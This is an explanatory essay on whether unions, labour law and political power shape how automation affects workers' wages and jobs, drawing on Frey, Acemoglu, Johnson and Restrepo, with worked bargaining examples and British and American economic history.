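# Do Institutions Decide What New Technology Does to Workers?

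## The claim and its rivals

Industrial robots do much the same work in every country, such as welding, painting and carrying parts, which people used to do. But economists have found different effects on workers in different countries. In the American regions whose industries bought the most robots, employment and wages fell relative to the rest of the country. In *Learning From Automation Anxiety of the Past*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, the Oxford economist Carl Benedikt Frey cites an estimate of about 3.3 jobs lost per robot. Researchers who studied German regions in a similar way found no fall in total employment.

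Institutions may be one reason. German employees can elect works councils, which discuss working conditions, training and new machinery with management, and German unions often bargain for a whole industry at once. Most American workers have neither. According to Dunn (2023), in *In an automated future, trade unions will be more important than ever*, Frey thinks this could matter because, where workers bargain collectively, a firm that gives a task to a robot tends to find or create another job for the person who did it, and productivity rises too. But Germany also has large industrial sectors and many more robots, and a firm with growing export orders might keep its workers under any labour law. It is similarly unclear for the power loom, the computer and artificial intelligence whether the technology itself or the laws and organisations around it determine what happens to workers.

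Three economists have done most to make the case for institutions. Carl Benedikt Frey directs the Future of Work programme at the Oxford Martin School and became widely known for a 2013 paper with Michael Osborne, which estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs were at risk from computerisation. In *The Technology Trap* (2019), he traced the effects of machinery on incomes and political power from the Industrial Revolution to AI. In *How Progress Ends* (2025), he argued that national growth stalls where institutions fail to adapt to new technology. Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, both at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with James Robinson. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they examined when ordinary people gained from technical change over the past thousand years.

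All three reject the "productivity bandwagon", Acemoglu and Johnson's term for the idea that technical progress automatically raises productivity and that everyone then benefits (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Definitions for Key Terms Used in Power and Progress*). Frey writes that "the real challenge lies in the sphere of policy, not technology". Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) write in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, "Whether workers gain or not depends on who has power." Johnson says in MIT Sloan's *What is techno-optimism?* that workers' gains from the Industrial Revolution required "a complete change in the institutional fabric of British society".

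### The terms of the dispute

Acemoglu (2025), in *Nobel Lecture*, uses "institutions" broadly, for the economic arrangements that shape incentives and opportunities (property rights, contract law, public education) and the political arrangements that distribute power, including how officials interpret and enforce the rules. In the dispute about workers, the word refers more narrowly to the laws, organisations and policies that shape bargaining and incomes, mainly unions, labour law, voting rights, public assistance and taxes.

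Automation means that machines or software take over tasks that people did before. A task is one part of a job. A supermarket worker may stock shelves, track inventory and answer customers' questions, and a new system may take over only the inventory tracking. The future of the job then depends on what other work the employer finds for that person.

The labour share is the part of national or industry income that goes to workers. Bargaining power is the share of a job's rent that the worker obtains, where rent is the income above what is needed to keep the worker and the firm in the arrangement. Suppose a worker produces goods worth £100 a day and could earn £60 elsewhere, while the firm would earn nothing from the post if it stood empty. The £40 difference is the rent they can bargain over. A worker who obtains a quarter of it earns £70 a day, and one who obtains half earns £80.

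Now the firm installs a machine that raises output to £140 a day, after the cost of the machine, and wages elsewhere stay at £60. The rent doubles to £80. The worker with a quarter of it now earns £80, and the worker with half earns £100. Both have gained, the stronger bargainer by twice as much. Yet the labour share has fallen in both cases, from 70 to 57 per cent and from 80 to 71 per cent. Workers' share of income can therefore fall while their pay rises, so a study of the labour share alone does not show whether wages rose or fell.

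### Four channels

Acemoglu uses a curve to describe how institutions might change what a technology does to workers. One axis measures the wellbeing of a richer group (owners, managers, the highly skilled) and the other that of less educated workers, and each point on the curve is a combination that a society could reach. A society can move along the curve without any change in technology, for instance when unions weaken and the richer group gains at the workers' expense. The curve can also shift, because firms and researchers choose which technologies to develop. In Acemoglu's account of the United States since about 1980, workers first lost bargaining power, and companies then put their effort into automation, which tilted the curve further against workers. He also allows for a worse case, in which firms automate tasks that people would still do more cheaply, so the whole curve moves inward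 and total output falls.

On this view, institutions may affect what technology does to workers through four channels, two of which involve the technology itself. First, institutions may affect which of the available machines firms adopt. In Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *In Conversation with Daron Acemoglu*, Acemoglu gives the example of a union that only asks for higher wages, which gives the employer a stronger reason to automate. Second, institutions may affect which machines people invent. MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2024), in which Acemoglu and Johnson answer readers of their book, cites renewable energy, whose cost fell steeply after research and investment were deliberately redirected.

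The other two channels operate once the machine is in place. Institutions may affect how workers and owners divide the gains. When shipping companies on the American west coast introduced containers, the dockworkers' union bargained over how to reorganise the work instead of trying to block them, and by Acemoglu's account it won higher wages. Institutions may also affect what happens to displaced workers. Frey recommends wage insurance, which makes up part of the lost pay when someone displaced by a machine has to take a worse-paid job.

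These channels need not work in the same direction. When a union demands and wins a larger share of the gains for its members, that demand may also lead the employer to buy the next machine sooner. Acemoglu therefore cares about the form of a union as well as its strength. American labour law tends to confine bargaining to a single workplace, so an employer who gets rid of the union there gains a cost advantage over competitors, and the union has little reason to look beyond its own members' pay. He would prefer sector-wide bargaining, as in the Nordic countries, where unions take account of investment and productivity. If he is right, the number of union members is a poor measure of the institution that matters, because it leaves out how unions bargain.

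### Three positions

Some people think the nature of a technology explains most of what happens to workers. The productivity bandwagon is the optimistic version of this view. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) give a starker version in *The future of AI is already written*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs, and they argue that AI agents able to replace human labour completely "will inevitably be created" because such agents will be far more useful than tools that only assist people. In their view, society can choose only whether to hasten the change or wait for others to make it.

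If they are right, institutions can do little to influence invention or adoption beyond changing when they happen. But governments could still tax the owners of the agents and support the people the agents replaced. People's lives could therefore differ widely even if it is already determined which machines will exist.

Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson think that institutions change what a technology does to workers, but that the technology's character matters too. Frey separates enabling technologies, which make workers more productive, from replacing technologies, which take over their work. Acemoglu and Johnson say that workers share in growth only under the right combination of technological and political conditions. They look for technologies that create new tasks in which people have the advantage, and for a political system that gives workers votes and the right to bargain collectively.

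Because the two views overlap, a large measured effect of automation does not decide between them. Acemoglu attributes 50 to 70 per cent of the changes in the American wage structure since 1980 to automation's uneven effects on different groups of workers. Someone who believes that technology itself drives such changes could cite that figure as support, but Acemoglu thinks companies and innovators chose to automate and could have chosen otherwise. The two views disagree about what would have happened under other laws, which the figure does not measure.

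The remaining position is that power in the labour market explains most of the outcome, whatever the technology. Bivens and Zipperer (2024) defend it in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, written for the Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a research organisation in Washington. They argue that excess employer power is the real cause of inequality and weak wage growth, and that talk of technology diverts attention from it. EPI goes further in its press release, stating that the uses of AI will "hinge entirely on the balance of power in labor markets" and not on anything intrinsic to the technology.

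One idea is that employer power holds wages down with or without new machines, in which case technology doesn't explain the low wages. The report's title expresses the institutional claim, which is that unbalanced power makes technology a threat. This implies that the same technology would do less harm where power was better balanced. The same people can hold both ideas, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

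### Strong and moderate claims

The strong form of the institutional claim is that institutions determine how a technology affects workers. According to an LSE review of *The Technology Trap*, Frey's premise is that whether workers lose their jobs to robots "ultimately depends on" how a society distributes political power. Acemoglu and Johnson also make a strong claim in the central sentence of *Power and Progress*, which is quoted in Pearls and Irritations' *Sharing the benefits of technological progress*. They write that shared prosperity came "because, and only when" pressure turned the direction of technology and the division of its gains away from arrangements that served a narrow elite.

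A single exception would disprove a claim that says "only when", and Acemoglu and Johnson come close to supplying one. When machines took over cotton spinning in late eighteenth-century Britain, cheap yarn created great demand for handloom weavers, who had some twenty good years although few of them could have had a vote. The gains did not last, and perhaps a brief boom in one trade is not what Acemoglu and Johnson mean by shared prosperity. Still, for a time the technology was enough to raise the earnings of people with hardly any political power.

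The moderate claim is that institutions change the size of technology's effect on workers, and sometimes its sign. Acemoglu also puts it this way in MIT Sloan's *What is a productivity bandwagon?*, where he calls the link from progress to general prosperity "conditional on the nature of technology" and on how people organise production and share the gains. In their answers to readers, Acemoglu and Johnson combine both versions of the claim when they write that power "determines (or strongly affects)" which technologies a society adopts. Frey told Dunn that there is "nothing magic about unions" and that their benefits are most likely where labour relations are stable. The moderate claim is more plausible than the stronger one but harder to refute, so it needs a definite test.

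### What would count as evidence

Union members often earn more than comparable workers without a union. This is evidence that unions raise wages, but it doesn't directly show whether they change how a machine affects workers. They do so only if the same machine affects workers differently with and without a union, which statisticians call an interaction.

The workshop from the bargaining example illustrates this. The machine again raises output to £140 a day, but it has now spread through the whole economy and reduced the wage workers could earn elsewhere from £60 to £40, so the rent is £100. In case A in the table, workers get a quarter of the rent and earn £65 where unions are weak, and get half and earn £90 where unions are strong. In case B, strong unions win a fixed £10 a day above the wage in other workplaces, whatever equipment the firm uses. All the figures are invented.

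| Case and setting | Daily wage without the machine | Daily wage with the machine | Effect of the machine |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A, weak unions | £70 | £65 | −£5 |
| A, strong unions | £80 | £90 | +£10 |
| B, weak unions | £70 | £65 | −£5 |
| B, strong unions | £80 | £75 | −£5 |

The interaction is the machine's effect on wages under strong unions minus its effect under weak ones. In case A it is 10 − (−5), or £15 a day, because the same machine raises wages by £10 under strong unions and lowers them by £5 under weak ones. In case B the interaction is zero. Workers with strong unions earn £10 more both before and after the machine arrives, but it lowers everyone's wages by the same £5. Anyone who compared only the two groups' wages would find a union advantage in both cases and might wrongly conclude that unions protect workers against the machine in case B.

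Case B fits the view that technology's own character determines its effect. If power explained everything, the last column would contain only zeros, and wages would be £70 under weak unions and £80 under strong ones whether or not anyone bought the machine. Real economies will be mixtures, so the useful question is how large the interaction is compared with the separate effects of technology and power.

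The size of the interaction between technology and institutions can depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a machine cuts wages from £70 to £63 in one place and from £80 to £72 in another. The second group loses more in pounds, but both lose 10%. A modest interaction may therefore appear or vanish when a researcher switches between pounds and percentages. If the machine instead raised wages in one place and cut them in the other, the difference would show up in both units. Such a reversal would be the most persuasive evidence for the institutional view.

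Even a clear interaction may not be caused by institutions. Places with strong unions also tend to differ from other places in their industries, schools and export markets, any of which could soften the effect of a machine. The best evidence would come from places that were alike until a law or a union's strength changed for reasons unrelated to technology. A machine may also weaken a union by removing its members' jobs, and Acemoglu and Johnson note that technology that makes it easier to monitor workers can shift bargaining power towards the employer. So a researcher who measures union strength after the machine has arrived may be measuring one of the machine's effects.

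The table also holds the machine fixed, so it cannot show how institutions affect which technology firms adopt or invent. If strong unions lead firms to buy different equipment, a comparison of identical machines will miss that effect. Evidence for such effects has to show that otherwise similar firms install or develop different technology under different institutions, and that the difference matters for workers.

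A study's findings also depend on whose wages and jobs it counts. In Frey's example, warehouse robots might make Amazon more productive, so that it expands and hires, which a union there would welcome. But competitors might then close. A study of Amazon alone would suggest that automation had succeeded under collective bargaining, whereas a study of the whole industry or region would also count the jobs lost at the other firms.

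## Theory: how the same machine can raise or lower wages

Economists usually begin with a market in which so many firms and workers compete that nobody can bargain. Each worker then earns the marginal product of labour, the output that one more worker would add. A firm that paid less would lose its staff to rivals, and one that paid more would lose money on the last person it hired. Unions and labour law play no part in setting pay here, so a machine's effect on wages depends only on the technology and the market.

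The Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula for output, is Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a). Y is output, K the stock of machines and other capital, L the number of workers and A a measure of general efficiency. The exponent a, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how heavily production relies on capital. The marginal product of labour is (1−a) × Y/L. Workers therefore receive the fraction 1−a of average output, and the owners of capital receive the rest.

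While a stays the same, wages rise in step with output per worker, as believers in the productivity bandwagon expect. Automation raises a, because machines do more of the work. If a rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while output per worker rises 10%, from £100 to £110 a day, the wage falls from £70 to £66. The wage would rise only if output per worker passed about £117. A machine that takes over many tasks but saves the firm little money is therefore worse for wages than one that takes over the same tasks and saves a lot.

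Acemoglu and Johnson argue more generally that average and marginal product tend to move together but don't have to, and that automation widens the gap between them. They concede to the optimists that wages do follow productivity if production has constant returns to scale (twice the workers and machines make twice the output) and firms can obtain more capital without its cost rising.

The same example shows how much this exception matters. Capital earned £30 per worker before the change and £44 after it, and this rise of nearly half in its return should attract investment. If owners add machines until the return falls to its original level, capital per worker almost doubles, output per worker reaches about £142 and the wage reaches about £85. The machine first lowers the wage by £4 but eventually raises it to £15 above its original level, without any change in the law. The formula doesn't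 show how many years this takes. And where there are several kinds of worker, only their average wage has to rise, so some kinds may lose permanently.

### Tasks lost and tasks gained

Acemoglu and the economist Pascual Restrepo replace the single number a with a list of tasks, ordered from those in which people have the least advantage over machines to those in which they have the most. For each task, a firm compares the cost of using a person (the wage divided by the person's output) with the cost of using a machine. Firms end up using machines for the tasks at the start of the list and people for the rest.

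The boundary between the tasks machines do and the tasks people do depends on what engineers can automate and what is profitable to automate. *Back to the Surplus* (Jacobo, 2022) sets it at the lower of these two limits. Suppose machines can do 40 tasks out of 100 but are cheaper than people in only 30. A union that raises wages may make it profitable to automate another five. If machines would be cheaper in 60 tasks but could do only 40, the same pay rise would not increase automation until the technology improved. A union's influence on adoption therefore depends on how advanced the technology is.

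When the boundary moves, workers first feel the displacement effect. If a coat takes ten hours of human work and a machine takes over four of them, making the same number of coats takes 40% fewer hours. The productivity effect works the other way. Cheaper coats sell better, and each extra coat still needs six hours of human work, but employment in the trade recovers fully only if sales rise by two thirds. Customers may also spend the money they save on other things, and trades that use the cheaper product may hire, as handloom weavers' employers did when machines made yarn cheap.

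New tasks add work at the end of the row where people have the advantage over machines. In the model, these tasks are more productive versions of existing ones, and they replace the oldest ones. Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in demand for workers the reinstatement effect.

In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) write that automation always reduces the labour share of value added (what an industry earns after paying for materials), while new tasks always raise both the labour share and the demand for labour. Automation may raise or lower the demand for labour, depending on whether the productivity effect outweighs displacement. A technology that only makes people better at their present tasks, which Frey would call enabling, has an uncertain and usually small effect on the labour share.

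In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) similarly find that, when they hold the capital stock and the technology fixed, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages. In their full model, capital accumulates and researchers can switch from automating tasks to creating new ones. Lower wages may encourage that switch by making further automation less profitable. So even without unions or labour laws, automation that hurts workers at first need not hurt them permanently.

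### Bargaining over the gains

In most jobs, though, firms spend money on finding and training people, and workers cannot instantly find an equally good job, so there is a rent to divide. This rent is output minus the cost of capital and the outside wage (what the worker could earn elsewhere). The worker is paid the outside wage plus a share b of the rent.

If a job produces £100 of output a day, capital costs £30 and the outside wage is £50, the rent is £20. A machine that raises output to £120 and the cost of capital to £40 increases the rent to £30. The table shows what happens to workers who get half the rent and to workers who get a tenth. In the last row, the firm has paid the extra £10 for the machine before negotiations start, so the two sides bargain as if that cost did not exist.

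| Situation | Wage, b = 0.5 | Wage, b = 0.1 | Firm's gain from the machine, b = 0.5 | Firm's gain from the machine, b = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No machine | £60 | £52 | | |
| Machine, both sides count its cost | £65 | £53 | £5 | £9 |
| Machine, its cost already sunk | £70 | £54 | £0 | £8 |

When both sides take the machine's cost into account, the machine raises the strong bargainer's pay by £5 and the weak bargainer's by £1. The interaction is the £4 difference, and it is also positive in percentage terms (about 8% against 2%). This is the simplest form of the institutional view, and it requires only that the machine increases the rent and that the firm has decided to buy it.

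If the machine also lowers the outside wage, it can raise pay for strong bargainers and cut it for weak ones, as in the earlier workshop example, because a weak bargainer's pay follows the outside wage while a strong bargainer's depends more on what the firm earns. Public assistance can protect people differently, by giving them something to live on if they refuse a bad offer, which sets a minimum for the outside wage.

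Where workers have little bargaining power, firms keep most of the gains, or new firms enter the market and compete away the extra profit. Acemoglu and Johnson also point to models in which employers can use force. In these models, higher productivity may lower wages, because employers have more to gain from coercing a more productive worker.

### When high wages stop a machine, and when they attract one

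The last row of the table illustrates the case against strong bargaining. Workers with half the rent earn £70, but the firm's profit after paying for the machine is £10, the same as before. A firm that foresees this has no reason to invest, a problem economists call hold-up. If workers could claim 60% of the rent, buying the machine would reduce the firm's profit by £2, so the firm would not buy it and pay would stay at £62.

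Both sides would prefer to agree, before the firm buys the machine, to take its cost into account. Workers would get £65 instead of £60, and the firm would gain £5. But workers may be tempted to reopen the agreement once the machine is installed. Long contracts and stable relations between unions and managers may prevent this, so a powerful union need not discourage investment if it can commit to the agreement.

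Acemoglu applies the same reasoning to people at the top. In his model, an elite takes a fraction of what workers earn, through monopoly, coercion or weak property rights, and workers respond by putting in less effort. The elite also loses if it takes more than φ/(1+φ) of earnings, where φ measures how steeply the burden of effort rises as people work harder. If φ is 1, an elite that takes more than half ends up with less than if it had taken exactly half. It may still take more if it cannot commit to restraint. Hold-up is therefore an argument for limiting power whoever has it, not specifically for limiting unions.

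High wages can also encourage adoption. The machine so far has worked alongside the employee, but another might do the whole job for £55 a day. A firm that pays £60 will buy that machine, while a firm that pays £52 will keep the worker. The worker who bargained for the higher wage loses the job and has to take the outside wage of £50.

This replacement is also wasteful. The firm saves £5 and the worker loses £10, so together they are £5 worse off. In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo show that firms have a reason to automate the tasks in which workers earn large rents, and that this makes the wage losses from automation bigger. Using American data for 1980 to 2016, they estimate that the waste cancelled 60 to 90% of the productivity gains from automation. This estimate depends on their model of how the whole economy responds as well as on the wage data. It also covers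 rents of every origin. Some workers earn more than they could elsewhere because of a union, and others because their employer chose to pay well.

A wage of £54 would be better for the worker in the example than the outside wage, and better for the firm than the machine. The two can agree on it if they negotiate over the individual job. But a union that defends a common pay scale may refuse, because a cut for one group would weaken the scale for everyone else, and an employer may hesitate to cut pay because it could hurt morale. The theory of wasteful automation therefore depends on wages not falling enough to save the job.

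Jacobo combines the list of tasks with wage bargaining in one model. Anything that improves workers' alternatives, such as more generous unemployment benefits, raises wages and the labour share but lowers employment and profits. It can also lead firms to automate more tasks. If support rises too far, profits become too low for firms to keep replacing their capital. When Jacobo fits the model to the postwar United States, neither technology nor institutions alone can explain what happened. Automation accounts for much of the fall in the labour share after 2000, but not for the rise in profitability and the fall in unemployment that began in the 1980s. Weaker support for workers accounts for both of these changes, but not for the changes in how much capital firms used.

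### The possibilities frontier

The curve that Acemoglu uses to relate the wellbeing of a richer and a poorer group is formally called the utility-technology possibilities frontier. In the mathematical version, a society can redistribute income in three ways. It can tax one group by a fixed amount per person and pay the other, or it can choose a technology that relies more or less on capital (a higher or lower a). The elite can also take a fraction of workers' earnings.

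Fixed transfers move society along a straight line, because the other group receives every pound taken from the first and nobody changes how much they work. Varying *a* traces a curve that bends back at the ends. If production relies almost entirely on capital, workers have so little reason to take part that output collapses and even the owners of capital lose. Taking a fraction of earnings discourages effort, so it shifts the whole frontier inward.

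If an economy already uses the technology that maximises output, compensating workers with money costs less than holding back the machine. This seems to weaken the case for steering technology. Acemoglu would have to reply that governments can rarely transfer money without reducing output, and that nobody has shown that the present technology maximises output. The case for a robot tax similarly depends on how well other taxes can redistribute.

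Society can also move along the frontier without a new law or a new machine. Acemoglu cites his research with Alex He and Daniel LeMaire, which suggests that chief executives pay lower wages if they have come to believe, often at business school, that firms exist for their shareholders. Acemoglu counts such norms among the forces that determine how firms and workers share revenue, so union density and labour law will not capture everything he means by institutions.

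The frontier also helps explain why people with power may reject a machine that would make society richer. Suppose that owners earn 10 and workers 5, and that a new technology, which newcomers can also use, would bring owners 7 and workers 12. Total income would rise from 15 to 19. A transfer of 4 from workers to owners would leave both groups better off than before, but if no such transfer is possible, the owners, whom Acemoglu calls economic losers, will oppose the technology.

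Political losers, by contrast, might do well out of the technology if they stay in power, but they fear that its arrival might cost them that power. Suppose an elite receives 10 a year under the old technology, 12 under the new one while it keeps power, and 6 after losing power, with an even chance of losing it in the year after adoption. If δ is the weight the elite gives to next year's income relative to this year's, then under Acemoglu's formula it blocks the technology when δ is greater than (12 − 10) / (0.5 × (12 − 6)), which is two thirds. The elite would therefore resist the technology at a δ of 0.9 but accept it at 0.5.

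The more far-sighted elite is more conservative because the extra income comes immediately, while the loss of power lasts forever. If the risk of losing power were one in four, even the most patient elite in this example would accept the machine. Acemoglu uses this mechanism to explain why rulers in Russia and the Habsburg Empire resisted railways and factories, which they feared would bring unrest.

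Workers who stand to lose from a machine can also obstruct it if their organisation is strong enough. A credible promise of compensation would give them less reason to try. Support for displaced workers could therefore affect which machines firms manage to install, as well as what happens to them afterwards.

### Which machines people invent

In the models above, firms choose among machines that already exist. Acemoglu extends the frontier to invention by letting inventors choose the value of a that gives the largest output after subtracting the cost of developing the technology. A subsidy for capital-intensive methods lowers that cost and so raises a. Acemoglu models researchers' beliefs in the same way, so a profession convinced that automation is the future also raises a, as if it had a subsidy.

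How far institutions can steer invention depends on the difference in returns between machines that replace people and tools that assist them. If the machines would produce vastly more, a moderate tax or a change in research fashion will not alter which kind gets developed. The founders of Mechanize believe roughly this about AI agents. If the returns are similar, a small intervention may be enough. The equations are compatible with both views.

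The theory of directed technical change holds that profits determine what kind of technology people develop. A technology is more profitable when many people can use it, so the supply of workers also influences what inventors make. Acemoglu (2000), in *Technical Change, Inequality, and The Labor Market*, suggests that nineteenth-century machines tended to replace skills because English cities had a growing supply of unskilled workers to operate them. Technical change over the sixty years before he wrote had favoured skilled workers. By this reasoning, a country that sends more people to university gives inventors a larger market for tools that graduates use. In NBER's *Technology and Inequality*, Acemoglu uses the microchip to show the choice inventors have, since it can go into a scanner that helps less skilled workers or a personal computer that helps skilled ones.

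Wage-setting can also influence which technologies firms invest in. In *Cross-Country Inequality Trends*, Acemoglu (2003) examines why wage inequality rose more in the United States and Britain than in continental Europe. Economists had offered two explanations: the supply of skilled workers had grown faster in Europe, and European institutions had limited wage differences. He thinks both are partly right, but that the demand for skills also grew at different rates. To explain that difference, he proposes that wage compression (a narrow gap between high and low pay) gives firms a reason to invest in technologies that make less skilled workers more productive.

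A wage floor can lead a firm to buy equipment it would otherwise reject. For example, a less skilled worker produces £80 a day and bargains for half of it, £40. New equipment that costs £15 a day would raise output to £100, but the wage would rise to £50, so the firm would get only £10 of the extra output and would not buy the equipment. If a union or a minimum wage sets the pay at £50, the worker earns £50 with or without the equipment. The firm then keeps all £20 of the extra output, which is more than the equipment costs, so it buys the equipment.

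A wage floor may also encourage firms to replace workers. A firm has no reason to replace a worker who costs £40 with a machine that does the whole job for £45, but it does if the floor raises the worker's cost to £50. If the floor exceeds the value of what the worker can produce even with the equipment, the firm will not offer the job at all. Wage compression helps less skilled workers only when the floor is moderate and they can use the best machine available.

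The effect on investment also depends on how a union secures its wage. In the hold-up example, workers with half the rent earned £60 before the machine and demanded £70 once the firm had paid for it, which left the firm with no gain. If the union had fixed pay at £60 in advance, the firm would have gained £10 and bought the machine. An industry-wide agreement works much like this fixed wage, because one firm's investment barely changes the wage it sets. Two unions with the same members and the same initial pay could therefore have opposite effects on investment, which supports Acemoglu's preference for sector-wide bargaining. However, workers in the firm that invests get less of the gain, at least until the next agreement.

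### Machines that weaken unions

Technology may also change institutions. Acemoglu, Aghion and Violante (2001), in *Deunionization, Technical Change and Inequality*, treat a union as a coalition of skilled and unskilled workers. The unskilled majority votes to narrow pay differences, and the skilled accept this because they would be worse off leaving. The coalition becomes harder to sustain when skilled workers' prospects elsewhere improve, for example through skill-biased technical change, which raises their productivity relative to that of unskilled workers.

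In a hypothetical factory with two unskilled workers for every skilled one, a skilled worker produces £100 a day and an unskilled worker £60. A software firm would pay the skilled worker £110, but moving would cost the equivalent of £20, so the offer is worth £90. The union can hold skilled pay down to £90 and divide the £10 difference between the two unskilled workers, who get £65 each. Then better computers raise pay at the software firm to £120. The offer is now worth £100, so the union can no longer take anything from the skilled workers, and the union collapses. Unskilled pay falls to £60, although the factory's own technology has not changed.

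The wage gap between the software worker and the unskilled factory worker grows by £15 in this example, from £45 to £60. If there had never been a union, it would have grown by £10, from £50 to £60. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the decline of unions amplified rising inequality but was not its underlying cause. In another version of the model, the union also makes it worthwhile for employers to train people. Skilled workers ignore this benefit to others when they decide whether to leave, so the union may break up too early, which would make the economy less productive.

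Their evidence is mostly about timing. In Britain, wage inequality began rising sharply in 1977, while union density kept rising until 1979. In the United States, inequality surged from the early 1970s, but overall union membership held up until the 1980s. At first, young Americans moved away from unions fastest, and college enrolment rose as membership fell. This fits a model in which people leave unionised jobs by getting more education.

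The timing of the American decline in unions is less convincing evidence than it looks, because membership had been falling since the 1950s in the private sector, where firms might lose skilled staff to software companies. Acemoglu and colleagues also accept that hostile laws and employers played a part under Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan, as did the shift of jobs to industries that are hard to organise. And union density rose between 1970 and 1985 in Denmark, Finland, Sweden and Belgium, which had access to much the same technology. If new technology breaks up unions under some labour laws and not under others, then whether unions survive it also depends on institutions.

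In *The rise and fall of unions in the United States*, Dinlersoz and Greenwood (2016) try to explain why union membership rose and then fell over the twentieth century while income inequality fell and then rose. In their model, a union must pay to organise each firm, and it chooses how many firms to organise and what wage to demand. Changes in the relative productivity of skilled and unskilled labour alter how much the union can win. Their simulations show that such changes could account for the pattern, but not that they did, since a wave of favourable laws followed by a wave of hostile ones might produce a similar one.

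In these models, the interaction between unions and technology is harder to test. In the factory example, a researcher who looked only at non-union workers would find unskilled pay steady at £60 and might blame the whole £5 loss on the union's decline, while one who ignored unions would blame it on computers. The loss required both better computers and a union that could not survive without its skilled members, so there is no correct way to divide the £5 between them.

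Measuring union strength after the machine has arrived exaggerates the protection unions give if the technology harmed workers most where it also destroyed their union. Measuring it beforehand may understate that protection. In the example, the unionised workers lose £5 and the non-union workers lose nothing, because only the unionised workers had extra pay to lose.

### Predictions with and without a definite sign

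A study of an effect's direction can refute a theory only if the theory predicts a definite direction. Without further conditions, these models do so for surprisingly few effects.

| Cause | Effect | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Labour share of the industry | Down |
| Automation | Wages | Up or down, depending on the productivity gain and the supply of capital |
| New tasks | Labour share and demand for labour | Up |
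| Stronger bargaining, with the machine already chosen | Wage gain from the machine | Larger, if the machine increases the rent |
| Stronger bargaining | Number of machines that firms buy | Down through hold-up, up through replacement |
| Wage compression | Investment in less skilled workers | Up if wages do not follow productivity and the job survives, otherwise uncertain |
| Skill-biased technical change | Union strength | Down, in models where unions compress pay |

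The most useful entry for the dispute about institutions is the wage gain from a machine that the firm has already chosen. Here the institutional view makes a testable prediction: among workers who keep their jobs and use the same profitable machine, those with more bargaining power should gain more. Once firms can choose their machines, the total effect on workers could be positive or negative, since a union that wins an extra £4 for those who stay may also cause others to lose their jobs. Studies of robot purchases face the same problem, because unionised firms might buy fewer robots because of hold-up or more to escape high wages.

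## The historical argument: Britain and the United States

Theory doesn't settle the direction of many effects, so Frey, Acemoglu and Johnson rest their case mainly on history, and largely on the same few episodes. British workers gained little from the first decades of mechanisation. Later generations in Britain and the United States gained a great deal, but since about 1980 many Americans without a degree have lost ground. The three agree on this outline but differ over its causes. Frey gives more weight to the kind of machine, while Acemoglu and Johnson give more weight to the balance of power between its owners and the workers who use it.

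### Frey's account

Frey begins with machines that rulers blocked. In MIT Sloan Management Review he mentions the Roman emperor Vespasian, who refused to move columns by machine because he feared unemployment, and King Sigismund of Poland, who in 1523 forbade craftsmen to devise or use new inventions. Guilds, which controlled who could practise a craft, opposed machines that made their members' skills worthless, and rulers often sided with them because they feared riots. According to a review from FEPS, a social-democratic research foundation in Brussels, Frey sees this resistance as one reason average incomes in Spain hardly grew between the first century and the eighteenth.

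Britain broke with this pattern. Its Stuart kings had also blocked machines, but in 1769 Parliament made destroying them punishable by death. Frey argues that this happened partly because merchants and manufacturers, who profited from machines, had gained influence in Parliament. Landowners also came to fear that a country without new industry would lose out to foreign rivals, and the guilds had weakened as markets grew. In China, the guilds remained strong. When a company planned a steam-powered cotton mill in Shanghai in 1876, they opposed the mill so fiercely that local officials refused to support it.

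Growth followed in Britain, but ordinary workers gained little from it. Frey writes that output per worker rose 46% between 1770 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) stagnated or fell for people on low incomes. *The Technology Trap*, as quoted in the LSE review, gives the same 46% for 1780 to 1840, along with a 12% rise in real weekly wages. Industrialists' rate of profit meanwhile doubled, according to Frey and Rahbari in *Automation and its enemies*. Historians call these decades Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s.

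Frey thinks the pause ended in that decade, as industry created better-paid jobs and workers learned the skills for them. Twentieth-century technology was mostly enabling. Electric motors let factory workers produce and earn more, and unions fought over their share of the gains instead of opposing the machines. The New Deal, President Roosevelt's reforms of the 1930s, gave American workers collective rights. Frey thinks the computer ended this period by taking over the routine work that had supported the middle class.

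Before industrialisation, institutions determined whether a machine came into use at all, and the guilds that best protected craftsmen also helped to keep their societies poor. In the twentieth century, institutions helped to divide the gains from technology, but FEPS reports that Frey considers technology itself the best explanation of rising Western incomes. Electric motors, strong unions and public welfare all spread within a few decades of one another, so Frey's narrative does not show how workers would have fared with the motors alone.

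### Acemoglu and Johnson's account

*Power and Progress* argues that early industrial Britain lacked both conditions for shared growth: new tasks and power for workers. Acemoglu and Johnson note that fewer than 10% of adult men could vote before 1832 and that workers had no legal right to bargain collectively. New tasks became important only with the railways of the 1830s. They became widespread after about 1850, when manufacturers began to hire more people for design, repair, maintenance and clerical work. American methods based on standardised parts gave unskilled workers more productive jobs and spread to Europe. Over the same period, Parliament gave more people the vote, unions gained the right to negotiate, and the law kept young children out of factories.

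The order of events does not fit the political half of this argument well. Economic historians broadly agree that real wages grew steadily from the middle or late 1830s, about thirty years before the main reforms. Most working men in the towns got the vote only in 1867, and those in the countryside in 1884. Unions gained secure legal standing in 1871. Acemoglu and Johnson could point to earlier and smaller changes, such as the Factory Acts of the 1830s, or argue that fear of unrest gave workers influence before they had votes. They also date widely shared prosperity to after about 1850. Still, the reforms better explain why wage growth continued than why it began.

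Acemoglu and Johnson describe the United States between 1940 and about 1980 as a second period in which both conditions held. Firms automated a lot but also created new work, and in the 1960s unions pressed them to train existing staff for the new machinery. After 1980 both conditions weakened. Companies automated some tasks and moved others abroad. *Live Long and Prosper* (Loungani, 2023) quotes the book's description of these two trends as "driven by the same urge to cut labor costs and sideline workers".

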